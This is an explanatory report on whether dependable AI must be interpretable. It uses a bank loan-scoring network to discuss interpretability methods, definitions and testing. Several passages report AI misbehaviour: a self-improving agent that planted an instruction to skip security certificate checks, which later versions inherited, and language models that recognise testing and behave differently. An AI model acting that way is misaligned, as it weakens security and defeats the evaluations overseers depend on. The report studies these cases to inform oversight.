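# Explainability and Interpretability as Requirements for Dependable AI

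## The model lifecycle and what it means to understand a model

Explainability and interpretability both mean how well people can understand an artificial intelligence (AI) system. This can involve knowing why a system refused a particular loan, knowing how it reaches its answers in general, or being able to follow the computation inside it. Laws, technical standards and AI developers all call for such understanding. The usual reason is dependability, which is a system's ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. On this view, a bank is not justified in trusting a credit model that nobody at the bank understands.

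Whether that view is right depends on who has to understand what, and at which stage of the model's lifecycle. A developer looking for a bug and an applicant who has been refused a loan both want an explanation, but the same document will rarely serve both. Suppose a bank builds a neural network that reads a loan application and returns a score that estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay.

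### One model from design to retirement

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), an international technical specification on explainability, divides the life of an AI system into inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. A slightly different division suits the bank: design, training, evaluation, deployment, operation, the investigation of incidents, and retirement. These stages make up the model lifecycle.

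At the design stage the bank has no model to understand yet, but the type of model it picks will greatly affect how well it can understand the result. The US credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted input variables and converts the sum into a probability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that FICO gives interpretability as a reason for this choice. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, writes that the law requires mortgage assessment decisions to be explainable, so some models are too opaque to be used there at all. The managers and lawyers who approve the design therefore need to know, before training begins, what sort of explanation each candidate model will permit.

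During training, the people who need to understand the network are its developers, who want to know why it misjudges certain applicants. They can change the system in response to what they learn, and ISO/IEC infer from this that a useful explanation for them refers to the system's own characteristics, even if an outsider could not understand it.

Evaluation involves people who did not build the model and have less reason to favor it. In the United States, *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued jointly with two other bank regulators, covers this work as validation, which includes assessing the model's conceptual soundness and analysing its outcomes. Analysing outcomes requires only scores and repayment records. Assessing conceptual soundness seems to require more, since a validator has to judge whether the way the model works makes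 sense. A loan-scoring network fits the guidance's definition of a model, but generative AI, such as a chatbot, is outside its scope. The regulators state that the guidance is not enforceable.

Once the bank deploys the network, loan officers must decide how far to rely on a score, and applicants want to know what they could change. ISO/IEC recommend that explanations for end users identify aspects of the input that those users control, and accept that such explanations may favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Staff who monitor the network also benefit from knowing which inputs carry the most weight, because they then know where to look for manipulation. Lipton points out that credit-seekers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which raises their credit rating without making them more able to repay. On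 the bank's network, the same tactic would lower the estimated chance of default.

Understanding of a model is often lost when one group hands it to another. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent. But the decision-makers who receive the list want to know how the prediction would change if they intervened, and whether the data are reliable under all operating conditions. The paper lists 112 questions that different users need answered about the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process and the quality of the model, whereas most existing methods explain only the model's outputs.

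Suppose that in the third year the bank discovers it has refused nearly every applicant from one town. Its investigators need the actual cause, because an explanation that merely fits the refusals could lead them to fix the wrong thing. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, argue that forensic and compliance work requires explanations drawn from the process that produced the decision, and an account of how the training data gave rise to the model. Applicants may also contest refusals after the bank has retired the network, and someone will then have to reconstruct what it did from archived weights, data and version records.

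Aviation guidance separates the people who build, certify or investigate a system from those who work with it while it runs. The first group is more likely to examine the network's internals.

### What is inside a trained network

The application form yields 30 numbers: income, debt ratio, late payments and so on. The network passes them through two layers of 100 units each and then to a single output. Every unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. In symbols, unit $j$ computes

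$$h_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

where the $x_i$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_{ji}$ the weights and $b_j$ the constant. Take a unit with a weight of 2.0 on debt ratio, 0.6 on the number of late payments and −0.3 on years at the current address, zero weights on everything else, and a constant of −0.4. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5, two late payments and four years at the address produces 1.0 + 1.2 − 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.6. That 0.6 is an *activation*, a number computed inside the network while it processes an input. Without the late payments the sum comes to −0.6 and the unit outputs zero. The weights stay the same from one applicant to the next, and the activations change every time. This network has 13,301 weights and constants in all, which is tiny. A large language model has billions.

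Training sets these numbers, starting from random values. For each past loan, the training program computes a score, compares it with what happened, works out how a small change in each weight would change the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After enough repetitions, the scores fit the records. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of training, and the specific behaviours emerge from training. Amodei credits his colleague Chris Olah with the remark that such systems "are grown more than they are built". Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) makes a similar comparison, imagining a gardener who has tended a tomato plant but still cannot say how it works.

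In a limited sense, the trained network is a short program that applies the formula above 200 times and then computes a final sum. Any computer can run it, but a person cannot read it as they would read another person's code. An ordinary scoring program might contain a line that a programmer wrote to reject applicants with more than three late payments. In the network, each of the 100 units in the first layer combines the number of late payments with 29 other inputs, and the second layer then combines the outputs of those units. Training adjusts the network to reduce error, not to make its calculations easy for a person to follow.

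Early studies of image networks found some units that each responded to one thing, such as cars or wheels. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers turned to language models, they found some units like that, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mix of words and concepts. The researchers called this *superposition*. A layer of 100 units has only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each of many concepts its own direction with only slight interference, as long as few of the concepts come up at once. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares units to letters of the alphabet, which have almost no meaning until they are combined.

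Such a direction is a *feature*, a pattern of activations that stands for something recognisable. The term can be confusing because statisticians use it for an input variable, and ISO/IEC define it similarly, as a measurable property of an object or event. In the bank's case, the 30 entries on the form are input variables, and features are the patterns the network has formed inside.

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for features without anyone having to name them in advance. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns the activation vector $a$ into a longer vector $f$ and then rebuilds an approximation $\hat a$ from $f$. In the simplest version, training minimises

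$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in $f$, which drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder's middle layer has many more units than the layer it reads, whereas an ordinary autoencoder's middle layer is narrow. Because there are so many entries and so few are active at once, each tends to track a single thing. Amodei reports more than 30 million features from one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The entries have no labels, so a person or another AI system studies the inputs that activate each one and guesses its meaning. The guess may fit only some of those inputs, so a feature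 labelled "coffee" can also respond to coffins.

A *probe* tests whether a model's activations carry information about a property chosen in advance. Suppose the bank's form omits age. An evaluator can collect the second-layer activations for several thousand past applicants whose ages the bank knows from other records, and train a small classifier to predict from the activations alone who is over 60. If the classifier succeeds on applicants not used in training, the activations carry information about age. The score may not depend on that information, and the evaluator has to intervene to find out whether it does.

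*Steering* does this by adding or removing a direction $v$ in the activations, $a' = a + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observing the effect on the output. If removing the age direction shifts the scores, the network was apparently using it. This is uncertain because the age direction may overlap with, say, length of credit history, and the evaluator may have removed some of each. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats steering as an important test of whether a feature causes a behaviour or only correlates with it, but also finds it fragile. The effect varies with the layer, the strength and the inputs, and a change that improves one behaviour can cause an unintended one elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

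A *circuit* is a group of features or units that together carry out a step of computation. A well-understood circuit is the closest anyone gets to recovering a piece of the model's program. OpenAI trained small language models while forcing most of their weights to zero, then pruned each model to the smallest part that could still do a simple task, such as closing a string of Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task records single and double marks in separate channels and combines these into one signal that a mark is present and another for its type. It then looks back through the text to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit still does the task after the rest of the model is removed, and removing its few connections makes the model fail. This explanation is about as complete as one can be, but it covers one trivial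 behaviour in models far smaller than commercial ones, and large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

Language models offer a further source of insight that other models do not, because many of them write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The scoring network does not produce one, but the bank might well use a language model alongside it to read payslips and draft letters. A chain of thought is in plain English, so anyone can read it without a probe or an autoencoder. However, it is an output of the model, like the answer, so reading it is not the same as examining the computation. OpenAI finds current chains of thought informative about concerning behaviour such as deception, but calls full reliance on them brittle.

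### Rival definitions

ISO/IEC complain of "terminological inconsistency" in the field, and the sources do disagree on terms.

They use "explainability" as the umbrella term. Because they want to help organisations comply with regulations that may use any of the labels, they don't separate explainability from interpretability, though they concede that "some circles" use the second word for what they mean by the first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does separate them in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. The relevant chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), uses "explainability" for the mechanisms by which a system operates and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output in light of the system's purpose. Paterakis and colleagues swap these two meanings. People who study network internals mostly use "interpretability" to mean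 a line of research. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Goodfire, a company that does such research commercially, is a typical example.

| Source | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | A property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour | No separate sense, apart from "intrinsic interpretability": the model holds its decision process in an intelligible form |
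| NIST | "How" the system made a decision | "Why" it made the decision, and what that means to the user |
| Paterakis and colleagues | "Why" the model made a decision | "How" the model made it |
| OpenAI | No definition | Methods that help people understand why a model produced an output |
| Goodfire | No definition | The study of how networks process information and why they produce specific outputs |

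The choice of definition matters when someone has to comply with a requirement. Suppose a contract obliges the bank to supply an "interpretable" scoring system. A lawyer who follows NIST's usage will ask for a clear statement of why each applicant got their score, while an engineer who follows OpenAI's will start training sparse autoencoders. Both can say they met the requirement, though they have done different things. Financial supervisors have their own usage. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human.

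The term "transparency" causes less confusion. ISO/IEC and NIST both relate it to whether information about the system, such as its data, design choices and limitations, reaches the people concerned. Machine learning researchers often use the word instead for models that a person can understand directly, and Lipton's analysis of that sense is still the standard one.

Lipton distinguishes three notions of transparency. *Simulatability* means that a person can work through the whole model, from inputs and parameters to output, in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one node of a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but they have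 no comparable guarantee for deep networks. A model can have one of these properties without the others. Lipton also cautions that decomposability does not guarantee insight. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or infancy, so a reader who treats the weight as the effect of vaccination can get the direction of that effect wrong.

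The meaning of algorithmic transparency has changed since 2016. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to the procedure by which a finished model produces its output, for example, a classifier finding the most similar past case and copying its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise requires an open mathematical process from input to output. Both tests differ from Lipton's and are much easier for a neural network to pass.

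From here on, *transparency* means the availability of information about a system, including its data, design, tests, limits and workings. *Interpretability* means the degree to which people can understand how a model works inside, and the research that seeks this understanding. *Explainability* means a system's capacity to give a stated audience the reasons for its behaviour in a form that audience can use. The definition of interpretability follows the researchers, and the definition of explainability stays close to ISO/IEC. The main advantage of separating the three terms is that each involves a different check: whether the information is available, whether anyone can follow the mechanism, and whether the audience got reasons it could use. This report keeps Lipton's original names for his three notions.

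### Four hard cases

Suppose the bank publishes its network's weights, all 13,301 numbers. This makes the network's workings transparent, but not its training data or tests, which the bank has kept private. ISO/IEC define a *closed box* as a system from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, and an *opaque box* as one that lacks intrinsic interpretability. People call both of them "black boxes". The bank's network is no longer a closed box, but it is still an opaque box because publishing the weights does not make it interpretable. Sheh and Monteath observe that a printout of every weight and activation would technically count as an explanation drawn from the decision process itself, but that nobody could use it for all but trivial problems.

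The model also fails simulatability in any reasonable time. One score takes 13,100 multiplications, which would take a person about 36 hours at ten seconds each. That person would get the correct score but no better idea of why it was high, which suggests that simulatability is a weaker guide to understanding than it looks. Decomposability holds for the inputs but not for the hidden units. The model lacks algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense but has it in the later sense, because the mathematics from input to output is entirely open. The applicant gets no explanation. Publication does help interpretability in one way, because outside researchers can now attach their own probes and autoencoders. Goodfire is optimistic for much the same reason, since all the information is available and researchers lack only the knowledge of how to read it.

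A decision tree with 10,000 nodes explains single loan decisions very well. Each internal node tests a simple condition, such as whether the debt ratio exceeds 0.4, and each leaf gives a verdict, so the tree is fully decomposable. If the tree is well balanced, it has about 5,000 leaves, and any one applicant reaches a verdict after only 12 or 13 tests, which a loan officer can read aloud.

Lipton suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one for the total size of a model and one for the computation behind a single prediction. This tree meets the second standard but not the first, because no one can hold 5,000 rules in mind. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* makes the same point about any very large collection of simple rules, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* keeps its own trees simulatable by limiting their depth. Lipton even suggests that a compact neural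 network could be more transparent than a deep tree, which seems right for simulatability but doubtful for decomposability. Despite the tree's size, an auditor can have a computer search its nodes and get a definite answer about whether postcode affects any decision. No such search works on the network, where postcode would have a small effect on everything. Whether the tree has algorithmic transparency depends on the procedure that grew it, not on its number of nodes.

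A model might consist entirely of three rules over unnamed variables: if $x_7$ is above 0.42, refuse; otherwise, if $x_{12}$ is below 3, refuse; otherwise, approve. A person could easily simulate it, but it fails Lipton's criterion of decomposability, which excludes models with anonymous inputs. An applicant who learns that $x_7$ was too high can't use that information. NIST's distinction is most helpful here, because the mechanism is completely clear but the meaning of the output is completely obscure. In the usage adopted above, the list's internal workings are about as interpretable as a model's can be, yet it offers no explainability to an applicant.

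How serious this is depends on why the names are missing. If the bank has merely withheld them, the problem is a lack of transparency, and a one-page key would fix it. But ISO/IEC warn that a model's input variables need not correspond to what the user typed in, and earlier processing might have combined a dozen entries from the form into $x_7$. In that case there may be no short name that describes $x_7$ accurately, and the three clear rules would depend on an input that is itself unclear.

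**An opaque model that gives fluent reasons.** Now the bank replaces the scoring network with a language model that reads the application, decides, and writes the applicant a courteous paragraph saying that the debt ratio was high, the employment history was short, and six more months in the job would help. No one can read the model's internals, so it lacks simulatability, decomposability, and Lipton's algorithmic transparency. It also has no intrinsic interpretability. Yet it is the only one of the four models that writes to the applicant in sentences, and many people would call it the most explainable.

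ISO/IEC distinguish a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the decision process, from a *justification*, which identifies grounds sufficient for the decision "without assumption" about what affected the process. They count the expression of either one as an explanation. A refusal letter that lists good grounds could therefore qualify as an explanation even if those grounds played no part in the decision. Similarly, Lipton describes an earlier system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second learned to produce explanations from what human players had said. The explanations could be plausible without describing what the first model was doing.

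The definition adopted here is stricter because it requires *the* reasons for the behaviour. The letter is in a form the audience can use, but it meets the rest of the definition only if its reasons are the ones that produced the refusal. The applicant would struggle to judge this. Sheh and Monteath think it may be impossible for an end user to tell whether an explanation was taken from the decision process or composed afterwards.

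## Does a dependable system have to be interpretable?

Any of these four models might predict defaults well, including the ones nobody understands. Whether good predictions make a model dependable depends on how the word is defined. The usual definition comes from engineers who were thinking of aircraft, satellites and cash machines.

### What dependability involves

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". It adds a criterion for judging a particular system, which is that the system must avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A system can meet this criterion without meeting the definition. An untested network could run for ten years without an unacceptable failure, yet nobody would have been justified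 in trusting it beforehand. People who ask for explanations tend to be concerned with that justification, while those who think good results are enough tend to focus on failures.

Dependability covers several attributes. Availability means that the system is ready to work when someone needs it, and reliability means that it goes on working correctly. Safety means that it causes no catastrophe for the people who use it or for their surroundings. Integrity means that nothing has altered it improperly, and maintainability means that engineers can modify and repair it. Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality. Understanding a model matters much more for some of these attributes than for others. The bank can keep its scoring service available without knowing anything about the network's hidden units, but it will struggle to repair the network if it cannot tell what is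 wrong with it.

Avizienis and colleagues also distinguish faults, errors and failures. Suppose the bank's records wrongly list many repaid loans from one town as defaults, and the network learns from them. The resulting weights are a *fault*, which lies dormant until someone from the town applies. The activations then go wrong, which is an *error*. If the error reaches the output, the bank refuses a good applicant, which is a *failure*.

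Engineers can deal with this in four ways, and understanding the network could help with each. *Fault prevention* keeps faults out during development. There is no trained model to study at that point, but lessons from an earlier network may improve the data for the next one. *Fault removal* consists of verification, diagnosis and correction, then verification again in case the correction broke something. Understanding probably helps most with diagnosis, because a test can show that the network is too harsh on the town without showing why.

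*Fault tolerance* means detecting errors while the system runs and recovering before they cause a failure. A probe on the activations might flag an abnormal state before the score reaches a loan officer. *Fault forecasting* means estimating how many faults remain and what effects they are likely to have. If validators knew that the network relied heavily on years at the current address, they could predict errors in scoring students before any applied.

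Fault prevention and fault tolerance improve a system's service, while fault removal and fault forecasting give people reasons to be confident in it. The case for requiring interpretability is mostly about those reasons for confidence.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Avizienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence". The acceptance may be explicit (as in a contract), unthinking, or unwilling because there is no alternative. An applicant with only one bank to turn to trusts that bank's network in this sense, whatever they think of it. Trust is therefore a stance of the person who relies on a system. Avizienis and colleagues consider trustworthiness, which is a property of the system itself, essentially equivalent to dependability.

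Arguments for explainability often conflate trust in a system with its dependability. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that errs in 2% of cases and gives no reasons, and a physician who errs in 15% but can explain every decision. It predicts that most stakeholders would hesitate to use the tool. That is plausible as a prediction about trust, but if the figures are right, choosing the physician would lead to 150 misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients instead of 20. Hesitating makes sense only if there is reason to doubt that the 2% error rate will hold for these patients.

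An explanation can also raise trust for bad reasons. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which laypeople based their trust on how faithfully an explanation represented the model, while domain experts based theirs on how well it matched their existing beliefs. These experts will trust a faulty model more if its explanation fits those beliefs.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for requiring interpretability is rarely spelled out, but it seems to need the following premises:

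1. People who rely on a system for something important must have a justification for doing so.
2. Behavioural testing, which judges a model by its outputs alone, leaves gaps in that justification.
3. Understanding how the model works fills the gaps.
4. Nothing else fills them as well.

The usual conclusion is that a dependable system has to be interpretable. That doesn't strictly follow from the premises, because a worse way of filling a gap might still be good enough. But each premise has serious critics, so it makes sense to examine the premises first.

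### Must reliance be justified?

*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* defends this premise on moral and legal grounds. People with a stake in a computational system, including the public, must assess its trustworthiness rather than assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious consequences.

The objection comes from *process reliabilism*, a theory of knowledge associated with Alvin Goldman. It holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable. Someone who learned from a textbook that 2 + 2 = 4 is justified in believing it without defending arithmetic. By the same reasoning, a loan officer could be justified in believing a reliable network's scores while knowing nothing about the network.

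This may be right about the loan officer, but it doesn't help the managers who have to choose between a good network and a bad one. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) also use Goldman's theory to defend opaque computation, but they still require a researcher who considers a verification procedure reliable to give reasons. So the premise still holds for institutions. How much justification they need depends on the stakes, and Ramachandram and colleagues accept that some low-stakes applications need no interpretability.

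### What testing leaves out

The bank cannot test every possible application, since there would be $10^{30}$ of them even if each of the 30 entries on its form had only ten possible values. It can test a sample instead. If the network makes a gross error with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent test cases reveal none is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. A bank that tolerates one gross error in 10,000 applications therefore needs about 30,000 test cases with no gross errors, which is feasible. *Dependability foundations*, a set of lecture slides, gives $10^{-9}$ as a design target for the failure rate in avionics. If that is a rate per hour, the same calculation requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

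Even the feasible figure holds only if the test cases resemble those the network will process later. Avizienis and colleagues call this resemblance *coverage*, and they think checking it precisely would take knowledge far beyond what is generally achievable. Testers also need to know the right answers, and the difficulty of getting them is known as the oracle problem. This problem is severe for the bank, which never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid.

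A system can also be highly accurate without giving us good reason to believe its outputs. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from ID photographs. They used more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, meaning it would rank a random member of the criminal group above a random member of the other group about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán argues that none of this justifies believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. The test with random labels shows that the two groups' photographs differ somehow, but not that the difference has anything to do with criminality.

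In the best-known reply on behalf of testing, the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Doctors are justified in prescribing these drugs because there is evidence that the drugs help.

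London adds that medical theories have a poor record when doctors put them ahead of trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped one trial of high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. About half of the drugs that reach the last phase of trials before approval fail there, although most had a theory behind them.

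London's examples are convincing about drugs, but AI models differ from drugs in ways that weaken the comparison. The most ordinary difference is that the conditions they work in change faster. Aspirin is the same molecule everywhere and human bodies change slowly, whereas a model may move to a hospital with different patients and record-keeping. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, notes that sepsis-prediction models widely used in hospitals performed worse when researchers validated them externally. If such a model gives a stable-looking patient a 73% risk, the clinician's decision depends on whether the model has picked up an early sign of illness or a quirk of the training data. London could fairly answer that external validation is a form of testing, and that it found the problem. Understanding the models would have been more useful than testing them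 only if it had allowed someone to predict the drop in performance.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on an AI agent that rewrites other agents. Researchers slipped in benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the agent added a lasting instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A good score on the original tasks would not have revealed the danger, but anyone who read the instruction could have seen it. This supports looking inside the system, though in this case that meant reading an English sentence rather than interpreting a matrix of weights.

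Unlike aspirin, the bank's network also faces adversaries. Fraudsters design loan applications to fool the bank, and they look for the cases that its tests missed. Testing the network on a random sample of past applications therefore gives little evidence of how it will handle fraudulent ones. Sheh and Monteath think that analysing a network from the outside is all one might expect in applications such as finding similar images, especially where there is no adversary, which implies that such analysis is less adequate where fraud is likely.

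Finally, unlike a drug in a clinical trial, some language models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. If they do, more tests of the same kind would add little evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

London's own proposals partly meet these objections. They would restrict each medical system to tasks on which it has proved accurate, test it on several data sets, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it after deployment. This is a much higher standard than a good score on held-out data. A bank with a stable population of customers might well meet it, leaving only small gaps. The gaps are much larger for a language model that can detect when it is being tested or that people are attacking.

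### Does understanding fill the gaps?

The company BenevolentAI used its system for searching biomedical data to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system's knowledge graph displayed the reasons. Baricitinib inhibits a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells, binds another that affects infectiousness, and acts on signalling pathways. Three rival drugs did only the first of these. A pharmacologist can check each link against laboratory evidence, which would be impossible if the system gave only a ranking of drugs.

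Durán accepts that such transparency offers one kind of justification but denies that it is enough. Wu and Zhang could identify the facial traits and internal functions behind their network's accuracy and still have no reason to believe its outputs. Durán argues that it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it.

The objection is sound as far as it goes, but the same example also supports the use of explanations. An analyst who learned that the network relied on the curvature of the mouth would have an excellent reason to distrust it. Durán partly concedes this in a footnote, where a defender of explanation methods replies that such methods could reveal that the network ignores everything scientifically relevant. To justify either trust or distrust, the analyst needs knowledge from outside the model: pharmacology for baricitinib, and some understanding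 of faces and crime for the classifier. People who understand a system know what they would be relying on, but they still have to judge whether to rely on it.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a related point in *Against Interpretability* (2020), which disputes that there is a "black box problem". According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary, Krishnan distinguishes the causes of an output from its justification. If someone asks a person why they reached a conclusion, describing which neurons fired does not answer the question. Similarly, a complete circuit diagram of the bank's network could be accurate without giving anyone a reason to think the score is right.

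A model can also be opaque in more than one way. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* separates *inference opacity*, where experts cannot say why a model turns a given input into its output, from *training opacity*, where they cannot say how the data produced the parameters. Suppose the bank's validators discover that the network penalises everyone from the town. They have reduced the inference opacity, but they still don't know that mislabelled records caused the penalty, and retraining on the same records would bring it back.

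London's history of failed medical theories applies here too. An engineer who finds a plausible mechanism in a network ought to test it, just as a surgeon ought to test a plausible theory of cancer. Understanding is often most useful for deciding where to test next. The premise is therefore only partly true. Understanding can narrow the gaps if it is correct and someone combines it with knowledge of the subject.

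### What else could justify reliance

Durán and Formanek offer the most developed alternative, which they call *computational reliabilism*. They begin from the idea that a process is opaque to people who cannot access and check every step of the justification for its result. By this standard most scientific computing is opaque, including simulations in which scientists wrote every equation, because there are too many steps to check. If opacity ruled out justified belief, scientists would not be justified in believing the results of most scientific computing, including much that does not involve neural networks.

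Durán and Formanek's solution adapts Goldman's theory of justification. A person's belief about a result is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, and the reasons for considering the simulation reliable can come from outside it. They name four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. These sources differ in strength, since verification can draw on mathematics while an expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic, but Durán and Formanek give no way to measure the difference. They also admit they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends. Durán later extended the theory to machine learning, with indicators of reliability that include social and scientific practice as well as technical performance.

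Under this approach, the bank could use robustness analysis to detect some faults but not others. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy that started from the same conditions. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other used populations in grid cells. When such different models agree, the result is less likely to be an artefact of either. The bank could likewise train five different types of model and compare their scores. But all five would learn from the same records, so if those records are wrong about the town, all five may make the same mistake. Avizienis and colleagues call these *common-mode failures*. Comparing the scores would not reveal the shared fault, but inspecting one of the models might.

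Engineers can also make the whole service dependable without making the model so. According to Avizienis and colleagues, when one system depends on another that isn't dependable enough, the first system's owners can improve the other system, depend on it less, or add ways to tolerate its failures. The bank could let the network approve small loans and send everything else to a person. It could also constrain the network. Ramachandram and colleagues suggest monotonic constraints for financial risk scoring, which the bank could impose here by forbidding negative weights on any path from late payments to the output. An extra late payment could then never lower the estimated chance of default, whatever else the hidden units computed.

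This might count as understanding, since it is knowledge of how the model works inside. The more broadly we define understanding, the easier it is to defend the claim that nothing else works as well, but the less that claim requires of anyone. Human review can also fail, because people who work with an automated system may come to trust it too much to check it.

Krishnan suggests instead asking what the interpretability is for. It is often a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve that. If the bank wants to know whether it refuses more creditworthy applicants from one group than from another, it can start by comparing outcomes. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept, but advises stating the aim first, because demanding interpretability treats one possible solution as if it were the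 problem.

Human experts seem to refute the idea that a dependable system must be interpretable. Patients rely on doctors, often with good reason, even though a doctor's judgement depends on what London calls an associationist model in the clinician's head. Other people cannot inspect this model, and the doctor may be unable to describe it. Sheh and Monteath likewise observe that much human decision-making does not come from conscious thought.

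The comparison with human experts has limits. People have long experience of how other people fail, and one doctor's odd habit affects only that doctor's patients, while a fault in a widely used model affects everyone who uses it. But the bank can run its network on 30,000 old applications in an afternoon and repeat the test exactly, which it could never do with a loan officer. The opacity of human experts shows that people can justifiably rely on a process they don't understand, but not that the grounds for relying on people carry over to models.

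### Interpretable models and the price of accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by starting with a model that people can understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that work on explaining black boxes perpetuates serious misconceptions. If a simpler, explanatory model agreed with the bank's network on every applicant, the bank could use the simpler model and discard the network. If the two disagree on some applicants, the explanation is wrong for those applicants, and people may not know which ones they are. An interpretable model has no such discrepancy because it serves as its own explanation.

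Critics answer that simple models may be less accurate. Some have suggested that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy in medical AI may be a "lethal prejudice", since patients would suffer from the additional errors. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. This preference matters even if only results count, because an accurate model can't help patients if doctors ignore it.

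Whether accuracy really suffers is partly an empirical matter. Vijayaraghavan, a researcher writing on a personal blog, presents an argument from *Rashomon sets*. If $f^*$ is the best model available and $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, the Rashomon set contains every model that is almost as good:

$$\{f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the extra error one is willing to accept. If the set is large and has a suitable shape, it should contain an interpretable model. One sign of a large set is that different classes of model perform about equally well but make different predictions. Researchers have demonstrated this for tabular data and are still investigating it for images and text.

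The question is unsettled. *Transparent AI* includes a chart of a trade-off between interpretability and performance, but later reports research suggesting that the two need not conflict. Each may be true of different problems. Rudin's case is strongest on data like the bank's 30 columns, so the bank should have to show that its network beats a good interpretable model before using the network. Nobody can offer an interpretable replacement for a large language model, so Rudin's advice there amounts to not using these models for high-stakes decisions.

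### Necessary, sufficient or useful

The premises do not support the claim that interpretability is *sufficient* for dependability. The bank could completely understand a three-rule model and still find that it misjudges half of all applicants. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes defenders of computational reliabilism as saying that transparency can at best contribute to trust in an algorithm.

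The premises do not establish that interpretability is *necessary* either. The last premise would have to be that nothing else fills the gaps adequately, and the bank's network is a plausible counterexample. The bank could be justified in relying on a network that no one can read if it has stable customers, broad validation, constraints on the weights and human review of refusals. But reliability may not be enough. Smart, James and colleagues consider moral as well as epistemic justification in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, and the bank may owe an applicant reasons that have nothing to do with the error rate.

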